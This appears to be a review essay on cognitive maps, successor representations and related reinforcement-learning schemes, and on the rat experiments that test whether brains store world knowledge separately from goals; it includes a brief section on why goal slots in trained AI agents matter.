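# Cognitive maps and successor representations in brains as evidence for planning that works with any goal

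## The claim that brains store world knowledge apart from goals

A person who knows a town can walk to the bakery in the morning and the pharmacy at noon without relearning the streets for each errand. If roadworks close the usual street, they can use the same knowledge to find a detour. Psychologists and neuroscientists call this knowledge a cognitive map. It represents how places, or more broadly situations, connect, and it can be used for more than one purpose. An influential view holds that brains store this knowledge separately from the animal's current goals.

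The claim is that an animal has one store of world knowledge, whose contents do not depend on its current goal, a separate signal for that goal, and a planner that combines the two to produce a route or a course of action. Planning is goal-agnostic if this machinery stays the same whatever goal it receives. The rival view is that the brain stores knowledge and goals mixed together, perhaps as a set of habits that are each useful for only one goal ("turn left at the square"), or as a map whose layout is distorted around the places that matter to the animal.

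In a current version of the claim, Piccinini (2026), in *Allocentric navigation is computationally universal*, treats the map as a memory, with frontal brain areas supplying the goal and rule signals that determine which parts of it the animal uses. Piccinini compares this to route-finding programs such as A*, where the road network stays fixed while the start and destination vary. The paper's main result is a proof that idealised map-based machines can compute anything an ordinary computer can. The proof assumes unlimited, error-free storage, so it shows that such a design would be powerful but leaves open whether brains use it. The planner is the least understood part. *Goal-directed navigation in humans and deep reinforcement learning agents* reports that neuroscience still lacks a complete account of how a cognitive map might serve planning.

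### The claim in the terms of reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning, the study of how an agent can learn from reward what to do, gives the claim an exact form. Behrens, Muller and colleagues (2018), in *What Is a Cognitive Map?*, set out the terms. A state, s, is a situation the agent can be in, such as standing in the town square. An action, a, takes the agent to a next state s′ with probability P(s′ | s, a). The reward r(s) is a number for how good a state is in itself. A policy, π, is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. The value of a state is the total reward the agent can expect from there onwards if it follows the policy, with later rewards counting for less:

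V_π(s) = E_π[ r(s) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V_π(s′) ]

Here E_π is an average over what happens under the policy, the sum runs over the possible next states, and γ is a discount between 0 and 1.

In these terms, world knowledge is the list of states together with P, and the goal is in r. Suppose home leads to the square, and the square leads to both the bakery and the pharmacy. Reaching the bakery is worth 1 and ends the trip, and γ is 0.9. For someone who walks straight there, the square has a value of 0.9 and home has a value of 0.81. If the errand changes to the pharmacy, only the rewards change. An agent that knows P can work out at once that it should turn the other way at the square. An agent that kept only its old policy still walks to the bakery, where it now gets no reward. The old values don't help either, because the square's value is 0.9 on both errands and doesn't show which turn led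 to the reward.

Values and policies depend on both the goal and the world, so a brain area that carried only values and policies could not be the separate store of world knowledge that the claim requires. Model-based learning methods store a model of the world and use it to compute the value of an action when it is needed, while model-free methods store the values of actions in advance. *The successor representation in human reinforcement learning* (Momennejad, Russek and colleagues, 2017) examines a method between these two, the successor representation (SR), which stores predictions of future states.

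### From Tolman's rats to place cells

The psychologist Edward Tolman introduced the term "cognitive map" in 1948 for an organised body of knowledge that he thought spanned all domains of behaviour, not only space. He drew on maze experiments in which rats learned a layout without any reward and used it later (latent learning), or found new routes when the experimenters blocked old ones. Delmore's *Re-Charting Tolman's Cognitive Maps* argues that philosophers and psychologists, who often present the 1948 article as Tolman's break with behaviourism, are projecting later psychology back onto it. Behaviourism explained behaviour through observable stimuli and responses. Some of the evidence is also weaker than its fame suggests. *A historical examination of the evidence for cognitive maps* revisits Tolman's "sunburst" maze and points out that the researchers Bennett and Benhamou had by 1996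 rejected the cognitive map as a useful idea or as an ability of mammals. Neuroscientists had meanwhile linked cognitive maps to the hippocampus. Kubie (2014) recounts that John O'Keefe and John Dostrovsky discovered place cells in 1971, O'Keefe and Lynn Nadel published *The Hippocampus as a Cognitive Map* in 1978, and O'Keefe shared a Nobel Prize in 2014.

O'Keefe and Nadel thought Tolman's notion loose and set about specifying it. In their summary of the book, O'Keefe and Nadel (1979) describe a map as a set of place representations joined by distances and directions, which the animal builds up as it explores. A hungry animal can consult the map for a place that has food, then use the map to generate the movements that lead there from its present position. That is very nearly the whole claim. Hunger stays outside the map, but the location of the food is in it, and rightly so, because where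 food lies is a fact about the world. A map can mark the larder without breaking the separation. (The term r(s) in the equation hides this point, since it folds "there is bread here" and "bread is worth having now" into one number.)

They contrasted the map with two simpler ways of navigating: approaching a particular cue and making a particular turn. These change gradually with practice, whereas in their theory the map incorporates a new fact all at once. All three can lead a rat to food, so success alone doesn't show which one it used. A rat that always finds food in the right-hand arm of a T-shaped maze may have learned the place, the turn or some cue behind the arm. If the experimenter moves the starting arm to the opposite side of the crosspiece, a rat that learned the turn goes to the wrong arm, while one that learned the place still goes to the arm where it found food before.

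The hippocampus, where O'Keefe and Nadel located the map, is a curved structure deep in each half of the human brain. Signals pass through it in stages, and researchers record most often from the last, CA1. A place cell in the hippocampus fires when the animal is in one part of an environment, the cell's place field. In the neighbouring entorhinal cortex, which supplies much of the hippocampus's input, each grid cell fires at many spots that together form a triangular lattice. According to Behrens and colleagues, when an animal moves to a box that looks different, its place cells remap, so two cells with neighbouring fields in the first box are unlikely to have neighbouring fields in the second. The grid cells keep their arrangement relative to one another. Researchers call this wholesale change in the place cells global remapping. In rate remapping, a cell keeps its field but fires more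 or less strongly there. Both can follow a change of surroundings, but the claim concerns what the cells do when only the goal changes.

The prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, carries information about tasks and goals. The two parts that matter most here are the medial prefrontal cortex, on the inner surface of each half of the brain, and the orbitofrontal cortex, above the eyes. A simple division puts the map in the hippocampus and the goal in the prefrontal cortex. *Flexible goal learning involves coordinated population activity* starts from roughly that division, with the map in the hippocampus's CA1 region and value and decision-making in the medial orbitofrontal cortex.

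The anatomy is less tidy than that. Behrens and colleagues argue that the orbitofrontal cortex encodes the animal's position in a map of the task, made up of states such as having just chosen a certain picture. Monkeys with damage to the lower prefrontal cortex, including the orbitofrontal part, stop crediting a reward to the choice that earned it and instead spread the credit over their recent choices. *Context-dependent decision-making in the primate hippocampal–prefrontal circuit* describes a theory that the orbitofrontal cortex's main function is to represent cognitive maps. The dorsal striatum, a region beneath the cortex long associated with habit, may also hold some world knowledge. Gahnstrom and Spiers (2020), in *Striatal and hippocampal contributions to flexible navigation in rats and humans*, review an experiment in which people crossed a virtual island while shifting lava blocked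 their routes. Activity in prefrontal areas and in the caudate, a part of the dorsal striatum, tracked the change in distance to the goal. Activity in the rear of the hippocampus did not, although an earlier study had led researchers to expect that it would. The claim is therefore better understood as being about functions rather than brain areas. A map and a goal signal could share an area and still be separable, and two areas could each hold some of both.

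### Drives, learned values and present targets

In this literature, "goal" can mean an inborn drive, the value an animal has learned to place on an outcome, or the target of the current task.

Hunger, thirst and salt appetite are inborn drives. In *Incentive Learning vs Dead Sea Salt Experiment*, Byrnes places their circuits in the hypothalamus and brainstem, outside the parts of the brain that learn about the world. Mike Robinson and Kent Berridge ran the experiment in that title on rats that had never lacked salt. The rats learned to avoid a small stick that appeared before a squirt of intensely salty water into their mouths. The experimenters then injected the rats with chemicals that induce a severe salt appetite. Almost at once, the rats went to the stick and gnawed it, although they had never tasted salt in that state.

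By contrast, an animal may have to learn a reward's value separately for each need, such as hunger or thirst. *The positive valence system, adaptive behaviour and the origins of reward* (Burton and Balleine, 2022) describes hungry rats that learned two actions, one for food pellets and one for sugar water. When the experimenters made the rats thirsty instead of hungry, the rats did not work harder for the sugar water unless they had already drunk it while thirsty.

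*The nucleus accumbens as a nexus between values and goals* uses "goal" to mean the animal's present target, the internal representation of an outcome it has currently chosen to pursue. In *Prefrontal–thalamic goal states organize spatially aligned hippocampal maps*, Golipour, Mozaffarilegha and colleagues (2026) changed only this kind of goal. Their rats ran along a track with ten water wells, and between blocks of trials the experimenters changed which of the middle wells gave water. The rats worked for water throughout, and only its location changed.

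Drives, learned values and targets each require separate evidence. A hippocampal map that stays the same when the rewarded well moves might still change when hunger replaces thirst. The salt experiment shows that a new need can redirect behaviour immediately, but the stick was in front of the rats, so the result does not show whether they could have planned a long route to salt. The sugar-water result does not show that world knowledge is tied to one goal, because the rats may have known which action produced sugar water and lacked only a reason to want it.

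### Three tests of separation

Researchers can look for a separation between world knowledge and goals in an animal's behavior, in how its neurons encode the cognitive map, and in the effects of disturbing part of the system.

| Test | Clean result | Partial result | Failed result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Behavioural: give the animal a new goal | It takes a good route at the first opportunity, without relearning | It adapts to some new goals only, or needs some retraining | It keeps to the old route until trial and error replaces it |
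| Coding: compare the map under different goals | Place cells fire in the same places, equally strongly | The fields stay put but firing strength varies with the goal | The fields move, so that a key to the map under one goal is useless under another |
| Intervention: disturb the goal signal or the map | Disturbing either one spares the other | Separation holds in one direction only, or each disturbance weakens both | Disturbing the goal signal scrambles the map, or the reverse |

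The behavioural test requires goals that are new to the animal, because an animal with a separate habit for each of five familiar destinations will look flexible if it is tested only on those five. The test also requires a fair standard for what counts as relearning. Gahnstrom and Spiers describe a version of the water maze, a pool with a platform hidden just below the surface, in which the experimenters move the platform every day. Rats take a while to find it on the day's first trial, reach it far faster on the second and improve only slightly after that. The slow first trial should not count against the rats, because they could not work out the platform's new location by planning.

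The findings of Golipour and colleagues are a good example of a partial result on the coding test. When the rewarded well moved, 58.9 per cent of the CA1 cells with clear spatial tuning kept their fields, and only 9.3 per cent remapped globally. The rest were unstable even between blocks with the same goal. Of the cells that kept their fields, 40.2 per cent changed how strongly they fired. In the activity of the whole population, the difference between goals lay along a direction nearly at right angles to the directions that encoded position, so another brain area could in principle read off the rat's position without knowing its goal. The same data could therefore be taken to show that the map contains the goal or, by a more lenient standard, that its layout is independent of the goal.

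The same team then silenced the nucleus reuniens, a relay in the thalamus that links the medial prefrontal cortex with the hippocampus. The goal signal in CA1 weakened, but the coding of place survived. A clean separation would also require disturbing the map and finding the goal signal intact. Planting a new goal signal and seeing the animal plan a route to the new place would be stronger evidence still. Older lesion studies don't settle the matter, because they separate two strategies for getting somewhere, each of which already includes a goal. Rats with hippocampal damage are slow to find a hidden platform, while rats with damage to the dorsal striatum fail to approach a visible one and swim to where the platform used to be.

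The tests can also give conflicting results. A brain that thoroughly mixes world knowledge and goals in one code could pass the behavioural test if it rebuilt that code fast enough for each new goal. A separate goal signal might also not influence the animal's choices.

### Why the question matters for AI

Engineers who write a route-finding program know where it stores the destination because they designed it. They train modern AI agents instead of writing out their methods, so they have to investigate whether such an agent contains a general planner with a replaceable goal. johnswentworth (2022), in *What's General-Purpose Search, And Why Might We Expect To See It*, predicts that training will tend to produce one. If so, people could in principle read the agent's current goal from its goal slot, or overwrite that goal and keep the agent's competence. At least the planning habits that are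 useful for almost any goal would also survive the change, including unwelcome ones. In *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety*, Byrnes expects the programmers of a brain-like AI to have a different kind of slot, a "reward function slot" in their source code. That slot would exist by design, and its nearest counterpart in an animal is the inborn drives. Changing the reward function would change what the agent learns from then on, but might not change its current goal.

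## Theory: how one stored map can serve many goals

When an agent's goal changes, how much it must recompute depends on what it has stored. An agent with model-free values must relearn them, and one with a full model must search it before every trip. Between these extremes, an agent can store predictions of where it will go. The two most relevant schemes here are the successor representation (SR), which stores how often the agent can expect to visit each state under its current policy, and the default representation, a similar table for a fixed default policy.

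| Scheme | What the agent stores | What it must redo when the goal changes | What it must redo when a route closes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model-free values | The long-run value of each state or action | Relearn the values by trial and error | Relearn the values by trial and error |
| One-step model with search | Which states follow which actions, and the rewards | Search again | Correct the model locally, then search again |
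| SR | Expected visits under the current policy, and the rewards | One multiplication, which can mislead if the new goal calls for different choices later on | Relearn or recompute the table |
| Default representation | Closeness of states under a default policy, and the rewards | One multiplication | Correct the table, then one multiplication |

After a step from s to s′, a model-free learner adjusts the value it has stored for s:

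V(s) ← V(s) + α[r(s) + γV(s′) − V(s)]

The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets the size of the adjustment. The term in brackets is the prediction error, the difference between what the agent has just found and what it expected. The firing of dopamine neurons in the midbrain resembles this error. The rule takes little computation because the agent needs no map of the town. But the effect of a changed reward spreads back only one state at a time, and only as the agent walks the route again.

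An agent with a one-step model uses it to compute the best achievable value of a state:

V*(s) = r(s) + γ max_a Σ P(s′ | s, a) V*(s′)

Here max_a means that the agent takes the action with the highest total. This term makes planning hard because the best turn now depends on the best turn at the next junction, which depends on the one after that. Twenty two-way junctions in a row give more than a million routes. In *Linear reinforcement learning in planning, grid fields, and cognitive control*, Piray and Daw (2021) consider exhaustive search infeasible for most real tasks.

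### Storing where a policy leads

*Improving Generalization for Temporal Difference Learning* (Dayan, 1993) introduced the SR, based on the idea that an agent should treat two states as similar if similar states follow them. *Hierarchical Active Inference using Successor Representations* (Rangarajan and Rao, 2026) applied this idea to a simulated grid of five rooms. Clustering the squares by their SR entries recovered the five rooms, and the agent could then plan from room to room before working out single steps.

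To derive the SR, take a policy π and write T for the chance of moving from each state to each other state in one step under that policy:

T(s, s′) = Σ π(a | s) P(s′ | s, a)

The sum runs over the actions. T² then gives the chances for two steps, T³ for three, and so on. Adding them up, with a discount for each step of delay, gives the SR:

M = I + γT + γ²T² + γ³T³ + ...

The identity matrix, I, counts the visit the agent is making now. The entry M(s, s′) is the number of visits to s′ that the agent can expect from s onwards, with later visits counting for less. Multiplying the series by (I − γT) cancels every term except I, so M = (I − γT)⁻¹. Value is the same sum with rewards attached. If R lists the reward at each state, then

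V = R + γTR + γ²T²R + ... = MR

The claim about brains requires the world to be stored separately from the goal. R holds the goal, but M combines the world with the animal's policy, because T was defined under that policy. *Learning predictive cognitive maps with spiking neurons during behavior and replays* (Bono, Zannone and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with an animal that always runs from left to right along a track of four places. The row of M for the first place is 1, γ, γ², γ³. In the rows for later places, the entries for places behind the animal are all zero, as they would be if a wall stood there, although only habit stops the animal from turning round.

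An agent can learn M without ever storing T. After each step from s to s′, it adjusts the whole row for s:

M(s, ·) ← M(s, ·) + α[1_s + γM(s′, ·) − M(s, ·)]

Here 1_s is a row with 1 in the column for s and 0 everywhere else. This is the model-free rule with visits in place of reward. Suppose an agent repeatedly walks from state 1 to 2 to 4, with α = 0.5 and γ = 0.9, and each row starts with a 1 for its own state and 0 everywhere else. On the first walk, M(2, 4) rises from 0 to 0.45, but M(1, 4) stays at 0 because M(2, 4) was still 0 when the agent left state 1. On the second walk, M(1, 4) rises to about 0.2 and M(2, 4) to 0.675. With more walks, they settle at 0.81 and 0.9.

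Because predictions spread backwards slowly, the SR adapts poorly when the layout changes. Russek, Momennejad and colleagues (2017), in *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms*, placed a simulated agent beside a new barrier in a maze it had already learned. The agent updated the SR row for the square beside the barrier, but the rows for squares further back still predicted that it could pass through. It therefore headed for the barrier from the start of the maze instead of taking the detour. An agent that also keeps T can avoid this mistake by correcting T at the barrier and recomputing the SR from it by matrix inversion.

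The table is also large, with S² entries for a task with S states, so a thousand places need a million entries. But the agent can then get its values from a single multiplication at the moment of choice. Neurons could plausibly learn such a table. In a model by Bono and colleagues, connections to CA1 from CA3, an earlier stage of the hippocampus, change strength according to the timing of spikes, and the strengths converge on the SR. But Millidge (2025), in *Equivalence of Personalized PageRank and Successor Representations*, describes the SR's status in the hippocampus as still disputed, though the paper is sympathetic to the idea.

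### The old goal inside the policy

A small example shows how the goal gets into M. An agent starts at state 1, from which it can go to 2 or 3. State 2 leads to 4 or 5, and state 3 leads only to 6. States 4, 5 and 6 end the trip and pay rewards of 10, 0 and 5. Nothing else pays. With γ = 0.9 the agent learns to go 1-2-4, and the first three rows of its SR are:

| From | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
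| 1 | 1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.81 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 |

Multiplying by the rewards gives V(2) = 0.9 × 10 = 9 and V(3) = 0.9 × 5 = 4.5, so the agent is right to go to state 2.

Now suppose the reward at state 4 falls to 1, and the agent discovers this by visiting state 4 without walking there from the start. The table stays the same, but the new values are V(2) = 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 and V(3) = 4.5, so the agent correctly switches to state 3 on its next trip. A model-free learner would still hold the old value of 9 for state 2 and go there. Because the SR can compute new values from the same table, it passes many classic tests of flexible behaviour. In simulations by Russek and colleagues, an agent explored a maze at random, learned that one square held a reward, and then took the shortest path to it on the first attempt.

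Suppose instead that the rewards at 4, 5 and 6 become 0, 10 and 5. The best trip is now 1-2-5, and a full planner finds V(2) = 0.9 × 10 = 9. But the SR agent's entry for state 5 in row 2 is 0, so it computes V(2) = 0.9 × 0 + 0 × 10 = 0. This is lower than V(3) = 4.5, so the agent wrongly goes to state 3.

The agent has all the facts about the world and the rewards. It has learned that state 5 now gives a reward of 10, and if it started at state 2, it would compare the values of 4 and 5 and choose correctly. It makes its mistake one step earlier, because row 2 of M is based on the agent going from state 2 to state 4, which it did only because state 4 used to hold the reward. The policy behind M therefore still reflects the old goal. Piray and Daw write that goal information "infects" the SR's map. They call this kind of test policy revaluation, as do Russek and colleagues, and people often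 pass it.

Recomputing M from T solved the barrier problem but does not help here, because T also contains the old policy. The agent can instead recompute M repeatedly, updating the policy as it goes. It notices that it would now choose 5 over 4, rebuilds T and M for that choice, and finds V(2) = 9. Russek and colleagues let a simulated agent do something similar between trips. It replayed remembered steps and updated the table as if it had taken the best action under the current rewards. After 10,000 replayed steps, it passed the policy test. With too little replay, it could still handle a reward that changed along a familiar route, but it failed the tests with a barrier or a new policy.

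An animal that worked this way would pass the behavioural test if it could rest between trips, but it would fail the coding test because the current rewards guide every replayed update. Under the SR, that failure would be delayed, because M does not change when a reward first moves, but drifts later as the animal's habits change.

Another possible fix is to compute M under a policy that ignores rewards, such as choosing at random. Millidge shows that the SR is mathematically equivalent to personalised PageRank, which ranks web pages by how often a random surfer would land on them if the surfer kept returning to pages that suit the user. The links between pages correspond to T, and the user's preferences correspond to the reward. The same links serve every user because the surfer chooses among them without regard to the user's preferences.

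But values computed under a random policy can mislead an agent that can choose its moves. In the example, with rewards of 0, 10 and 5, V(2) = 0.9 × (0 + 10)/2 = 4.5. V(3) is also 4.5, so the agent has no basis for choosing the trip worth 10 over the trip worth 5. If the reward at state 6 is raised to 6, the agent prefers the worse trip. This happens because the random policy gives both branches at state 2 equal weight, although no sensible agent would take the bad one. Piray and Daw note that an SR for the random policy happens to pass the policy revaluation test they simulated, but that for any fixed policy one can build a similar test that its SR fails.

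### A default policy and a softer maximum

Piray and Daw keep the fixed policy but change how the values combine, so that a good branch counts for far more than a bad one. Their theory, linear reinforcement learning, builds on work in control engineering by Emanuel Todorov. It makes one change to the problem the agent is solving. At every step the agent pays a control cost for departing from a default policy, π_d, so its gain is

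g(s) = r(s) − λ KL(π || π_d)

KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far one set of probabilities is from another and is zero when they are the same. The constant λ sets how much the cost matters in comparison with the rewards. The cost is there for convenience: with it, the best values follow from a linear equation, without a search:

exp(v/λ) = M P exp(r/λ)

In this equation v lists the best values of the states that do not end the trip, and r lists the rewards at the states that do. P holds the chances, under the default policy, of stepping straight from a non-final state to each final one. M is now the default representation. It measures how close the non-final states are to one another under the default policy, and its definition closely resembles that of the SR:

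M = (diag(exp(−r_N/λ)) − T_N)⁻¹

T_N holds the default transitions among the non-final states, and r_N holds the rewards for passing through them, which are usually small and negative. If these rewards are zero, the expression reduces to (I − T_N)⁻¹, an SR without discounting.

The case that defeated the SR can now be run again, with rewards of 0, 10 and 5, no discounting and no step costs. Let λ = 1, and let the default policy choose evenly between the two options at states 1 and 2. Then

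exp(v(2)) = ½e⁰ + ½e¹⁰ ≈ 11,014, so v(2) ≈ 9.31

State 3 has only one exit, so v(3) = 5, which is lower than v(2). The ordinary average of 0 and 10 is also 5, but v(2) is the logarithm of an average of exponentials. The larger number dominates that average, so v(2) is close to 10. A planner without control costs would value state 2 at exactly 10. The difference of 0.69 is the natural logarithm of 2, which is the control cost of choosing one exit almost certainly when the default was to take either with equal probability.

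The agent then chooses by weighting each option's default probability by the exponential of its value, so it goes from state 1 to state 2 on 98.7 per cent of trips, and from there almost always to state 5. If the rewards go back to 10, 0 and 5, v(2) is again 9.31, now because of state 4. The agent has not changed M or P, so its planning is fully goal-agnostic, or close to it.

The approximation works well in larger simulations. Piray and Daw tested it on a tree of seven successive choices with random costs at each state, where its average cost was close to the lowest possible. In a 10-by-10 maze, a single default representation, with a small correction for each destination, gave the shortest path between every pair of squares. The correction is necessary because the equation requires goals to be final states, so a square that the agent used to pass through must become a final state when it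 is the destination. A similar correction accounts for barriers by adding a term for the wall to the old table.

The method biases the agent towards the default policy, and the bias grows with λ. At λ = 10 the example gives v(2) ≈ 6.2, which is still higher than 5, but the agent goes to state 2 on only 53 per cent of trips. A very small λ would remove the bias, but Piray and Daw argue that this would be hard for a brain to use. The method multiplies very small numbers by very large ones, which requires high precision, and there is a limit to how fast neurons can fire. At λ = 0.1 the agent in the example would have to represent e¹⁰⁰, a number with 44 digits.

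The default representation can still depend on past goals if they have shaped the default policy. Suppose that many trips to state 4 have shifted the default at state 2 to 99 per cent for state 4 and 1 per cent for state 5, while the default at state 1 stays even. After the reward moves to state 5, v(2) is about 5.4 and the agent goes to state 2 on only 60 per cent of trips. With a default of 99.9 per cent, v(2) drops to 3.1 and the agent usually goes to state 3. With a default of 100 per cent, v(2) is 0 and the agent makes the same mistake as it does with the SR. So the default representation is independent of the goal only if the default policy leaves a reasonable chance of taking the actions the new goal requires.

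Piray and Daw treat this as a virtue, because people and animals do have habits. In a simulation with four rooms, they let the default policy adapt over 1,000 trips to a goal in one of the rooms. When the goal moved to another spot in the same room, the trained agent did better than one with an even default policy. When the goal moved to a different room, the trained agent tended to enter the old room first and did worse. Habits in this theory vary in strength, and a large enough reward can overcome them. The theory also accounts for the Stroop effect, in which people are slower to name the colour a word is printed in when the word names a different colour, and for the finding that they make fewer errors when correct answers earn money.

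The theory is also limited by its assumption that the agent can bring about whichever next state it wants. Piray and Daw extend it to uncertain outcomes by first solving the problem as if the agent had full control, then choosing the actions that come nearest to that solution. This method can badly overvalue some states. If every action in a state leads to +10 or −10 with equal probability, the method values that state as though the agent could choose the +10. Piray and Daw knew of no experiment testing whether people make the same error.

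The other limit concerns what counts as a goal. M leaves out rewards at the end of the trip but includes the costs of passing through each state, in r_N. An agent that comes to dislike a muddy street therefore has to correct its map, while one that changes its destination does not. This seems reasonable for hills and mud, since they make places harder to reach for almost any purpose. But a preference about the journey is as much a part of what an agent wants as a preference about where it ends, and the theory builds only the first into M.

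### Reusing the best of several old policies

An agent can also get by without a neutral policy if it has a good enough stock of partial ones. Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, begin by splitting the reward into features of the world and the weight the agent gives to each:

r(s, a, s′) = φ(s, a, s′) · w

The features φ might record how much food and how much water a step yields. The weights w then change as the animal gets hungry or thirsty, while φ stays the same. For each policy the agent learns successor features, ψ_π(s, a), the discounted total of every feature it can expect after taking action a in state s and following π from then on. The value of the action under any weights is

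Q_π(s, a) = ψ_π(s, a) · w

If each feature marks a single transition between states, ψ is essentially the SR. Successor features therefore have the SR's weakness: ψ describes what will happen under an old policy, and the new weights may call for another one. Barreto and colleagues' remedy is generalised policy improvement. The agent keeps the successor features of several old policies, evaluates all of them under the new weights, and takes the action whose value is highest under any of them:

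π(s) = argmax_a max_i Q_i(s, a)

In the six-state example, suppose the agent has learned one policy for rewards of 10, 0 and 5, which takes the route 1-2-4, and another for rewards of 0, 1 and 5, which takes the route 1-3-6. Under the second policy, the agent has also learned to go to state 5 when a trip begins at state 2. If the rewards then change to 0, 10 and 5, state 2 is worth 0 under the first policy and 9 under the second, while state 3 is worth 4.5 under both. The agent therefore goes to state 2 and then to state 5, a route that neither policy takes from state 1. It could not have found this route by re-evaluating the old policies if both had gone from state 2 to state 4.

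Barreto and colleagues prove two guarantees. If the stored values are accurate, the combined policy does at least as well as every old policy, from every state. And its shortfall from the best possible policy is at most

2/(1 − γ) × φ_max × min_j ||w − w_j||

where φ_max is the largest size of the feature vector and the last term is the distance from the new weights to the nearest old ones. (Errors in the stored values add a further term.) The agent is sure to do well on a new goal if it has already solved a similar one. For goals that are not so similar the guarantee says little. In the example the nearest old weights are 9 away, and the bound comes to 180, although no trip earns more than 10. The method finds the best trip all the same, but the theorem gives no reason to expect it.

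The experiments support this. In one, a simulated agent moved through four rooms collecting objects of three kinds, whose rewards changed every 20,000 steps over a sequence of 250 tasks. Agents using successor features collected, on average, more than twice as much reward as agents using an earlier method of reusing old policies. In another, a simulated arm with two joints trained to reach 4 of 12 targets and also improved at reaching the other 8. However, the features in that experiment were the arm's distances from all 12 targets, so the designers had already given the agent the quantities its untrained goals would depend on. *Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Features and Generalised Policy Improvement* (2018), a follow-up, relaxes this condition by giving guarantees even for rewards that no weighting of the features can express exactly.

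*Optimistic Linear Support and Successor Features as a Basis for Optimal Policy* (2022) defines the combined policy as a function of the state and the weights w, which specify the goal, so changing w alone changes what the agent pursues. But the agent may have no general planner, only a collection of solutions to earlier tasks and a rule for choosing among them. An experimenter who tested only goals covered by those solutions could not distinguish such an agent from one with a general planner. The ability to switch goals by changing w is therefore weaker evidence for planning that works with any goal than it first appears.

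### Do goals decide what the states are?

All these schemes begin with a list of states, and a new goal only changes the numbers attached to them. In *Goals and the Structure of Experience*, Amir, Tiomkin and Langdon (2025) reject that starting point and argue that descriptions of the world and judgements about what is desirable arise together from the goal. Engineers who train a program to play chess define its states by the positions of the pieces, whose turn it is and whether the king has moved, but nobody defines an animal's states for it. A person who wants to cross a busy road attends to the crossing and its signal, but when looking for a taxi, the same person attends to the types of passing cars and whether they are free. The paper traces the idea to Dharmakīrti, a Buddhist philosopher of about the seventh century, who held that different objects count as cups because each will serve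 someone who wants to drink.

The formal version starts from experiences, which are sequences of observations and actions. A policy in a given environment makes some experiences likely and others unlikely, and a goal is an order of preference among these patterns of likelihood. Two patterns belong to the same "telic state" (from the Greek *telos*, an end) if the agent likes them equally well. In symbols, the states for a goal g are

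S_g = Δ(H)/~_g

where Δ(H) is the set of all probability distributions over experiences and ~_g means "equally good for goal g". The paper's example is a walk to the park by one of six routes. For someone who only wants to get there, all six fall into one telic state. For someone who also wants coffee on the way, they split into two, the routes that pass the café and the routes that do not. To learn, the agent changes its policy so that the experiences it produces come statistically closer to those in a state it prefers.

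With the simpler schemes, a new goal can require distinctions that are missing from the table of states, and then multiplying the old table by new rewards will not produce a plan. A map of places, for example, does not record whether a walker at the park gate has bought coffee. To reward only the walkers who have, an agent with an SR needs two copies of every place, one for before the coffee and one for after. Ten such errands would require 1,024 copies of every place. Amir and colleagues make the same point with a rat that must visit several locations in order, within set times, before it gets any food.

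Some of the walker's knowledge is still neutral between goals. To sort the six routes by whether they pass the café, the walker must already know where the café is, and must have kept that knowledge on days when coffee was of no interest. If the walker's memory had kept only the single state "gets to the park", a wish for coffee could not separate the routes that pass the café from those that don't. The formal account includes a model of the environment that gives the probability of each observation after any history of observations and actions. Amir and colleagues assume that this model stays fixed while the agent learns to pursue its goal, and they set aside how the agent acquires it. The goal shapes the summary that the agent draws from the model in order to act, but the model itself is knowledge about the world and doesn't include the goal.

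The neutral map that remains contains less than the one O'Keefe and Nadel described. It might store only what tends to follow what, with useful groupings made on demand. It also wouldn't be neutral towards every goal, since an animal can't record everything, and what it has needed in the past surely affects what it notices and keeps. The features in Barreto and colleagues' scheme are limited in the same way, because an agent that has only ever predicted food and water has no stored prediction of shade. So "the same map for any goal" has to mean any goal within some range, and experimenters who report evidence that the map is separate from goals should state how wide a range they tried.

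Recordings could in principle tell these theories apart. The default representation should not change when only the goal changes, and Piray and Daw suggest that grid cells carry a code of this kind. An SR should change gradually as behaviour changes, and some recordings fit that prediction. *Subicular spatial codes arise from predictive mapping* reports that an SR incorporating rodents' movement habits reproduces the firing of cells in the subiculum, the main output of the hippocampus. Under the telic account, the change should be earlier and more selective. Amir and colleagues expect the motivational coding of two sequences of events to differ only if the animal prefers one of them. They also expect the coding of sequences that serve the goal equally well to become more similar at higher stages of processing, even when the sights and movements differ.

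## Behavioural experiments: what happens when rewards or needs change

An animal that heads straight for a new goal may have planned its route, or it may have learned the route in its first few attempts. To rule out the second possibility, experimenters try to change what the animal wants, or where it can get it, without letting it practise the behaviour they will measure. For example, a rat learns that pressing a lever delivers a food, and later learns, away from the lever, that the food makes it ill. If the rat then presses the lever less before any more food has arrived, it must have combined two facts that it learned separately. Psychologists have used versions of this method for almost a century.

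### Learning a maze before there is food in it

Many psychologists in the 1920s explained a rat's behaviour in a maze as the result of connections between stimuli and responses. *Goals and Habits in the Brain*, a 2013 review, describes their favourite analogy, a telephone switchboard that connects incoming signals to outgoing movements. In one leading version of the theory, reward strengthened the connections, so a rat that never found food in a maze should learn little about it.

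In 1929 Hugh Blodgett ran hungry rats once a day through a maze of six T-shaped junctions. One group found food in the end box every day. Another found no food there until the seventh day. *Aprendizaje sin reforzamiento* (Croake, 1973) reports that these rats entered as many blind alleys on the seventh day as on the first. Once they had eaten in the box, their errors fell almost immediately to about the level of the group that had found food every day. Tolman and Charles Honzik got a similar result in 1930 in a maze with 14 junctions. They gave one group its first food on day 11, and by day 12 those rats did as well as rats that had found food every day, according to a textbook figure, Macmillan's *Latent learning of a maze*.

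The rats were hungry throughout, so neither experiment changed a drive. Their current target changed when they found food in a box that had been a place like any other.

Reynolds in 1945 and Meehl and MacCorquodale in 1949 used Blodgett's design but failed to repeat the result. Croake suggests that they failed because they used dry food, whereas Blodgett had used wet mash, and because Reynolds's rats had already run other mazes. These explanations came after the fact, but most studies favour the effect. Croake lists six positive studies of this type, including Blodgett's own. For a second type, in which rats mostly explored the maze freely before any food appeared, Croake lists nine positive studies and two negative ones, although one of the nine found differences that were not statistically significant.

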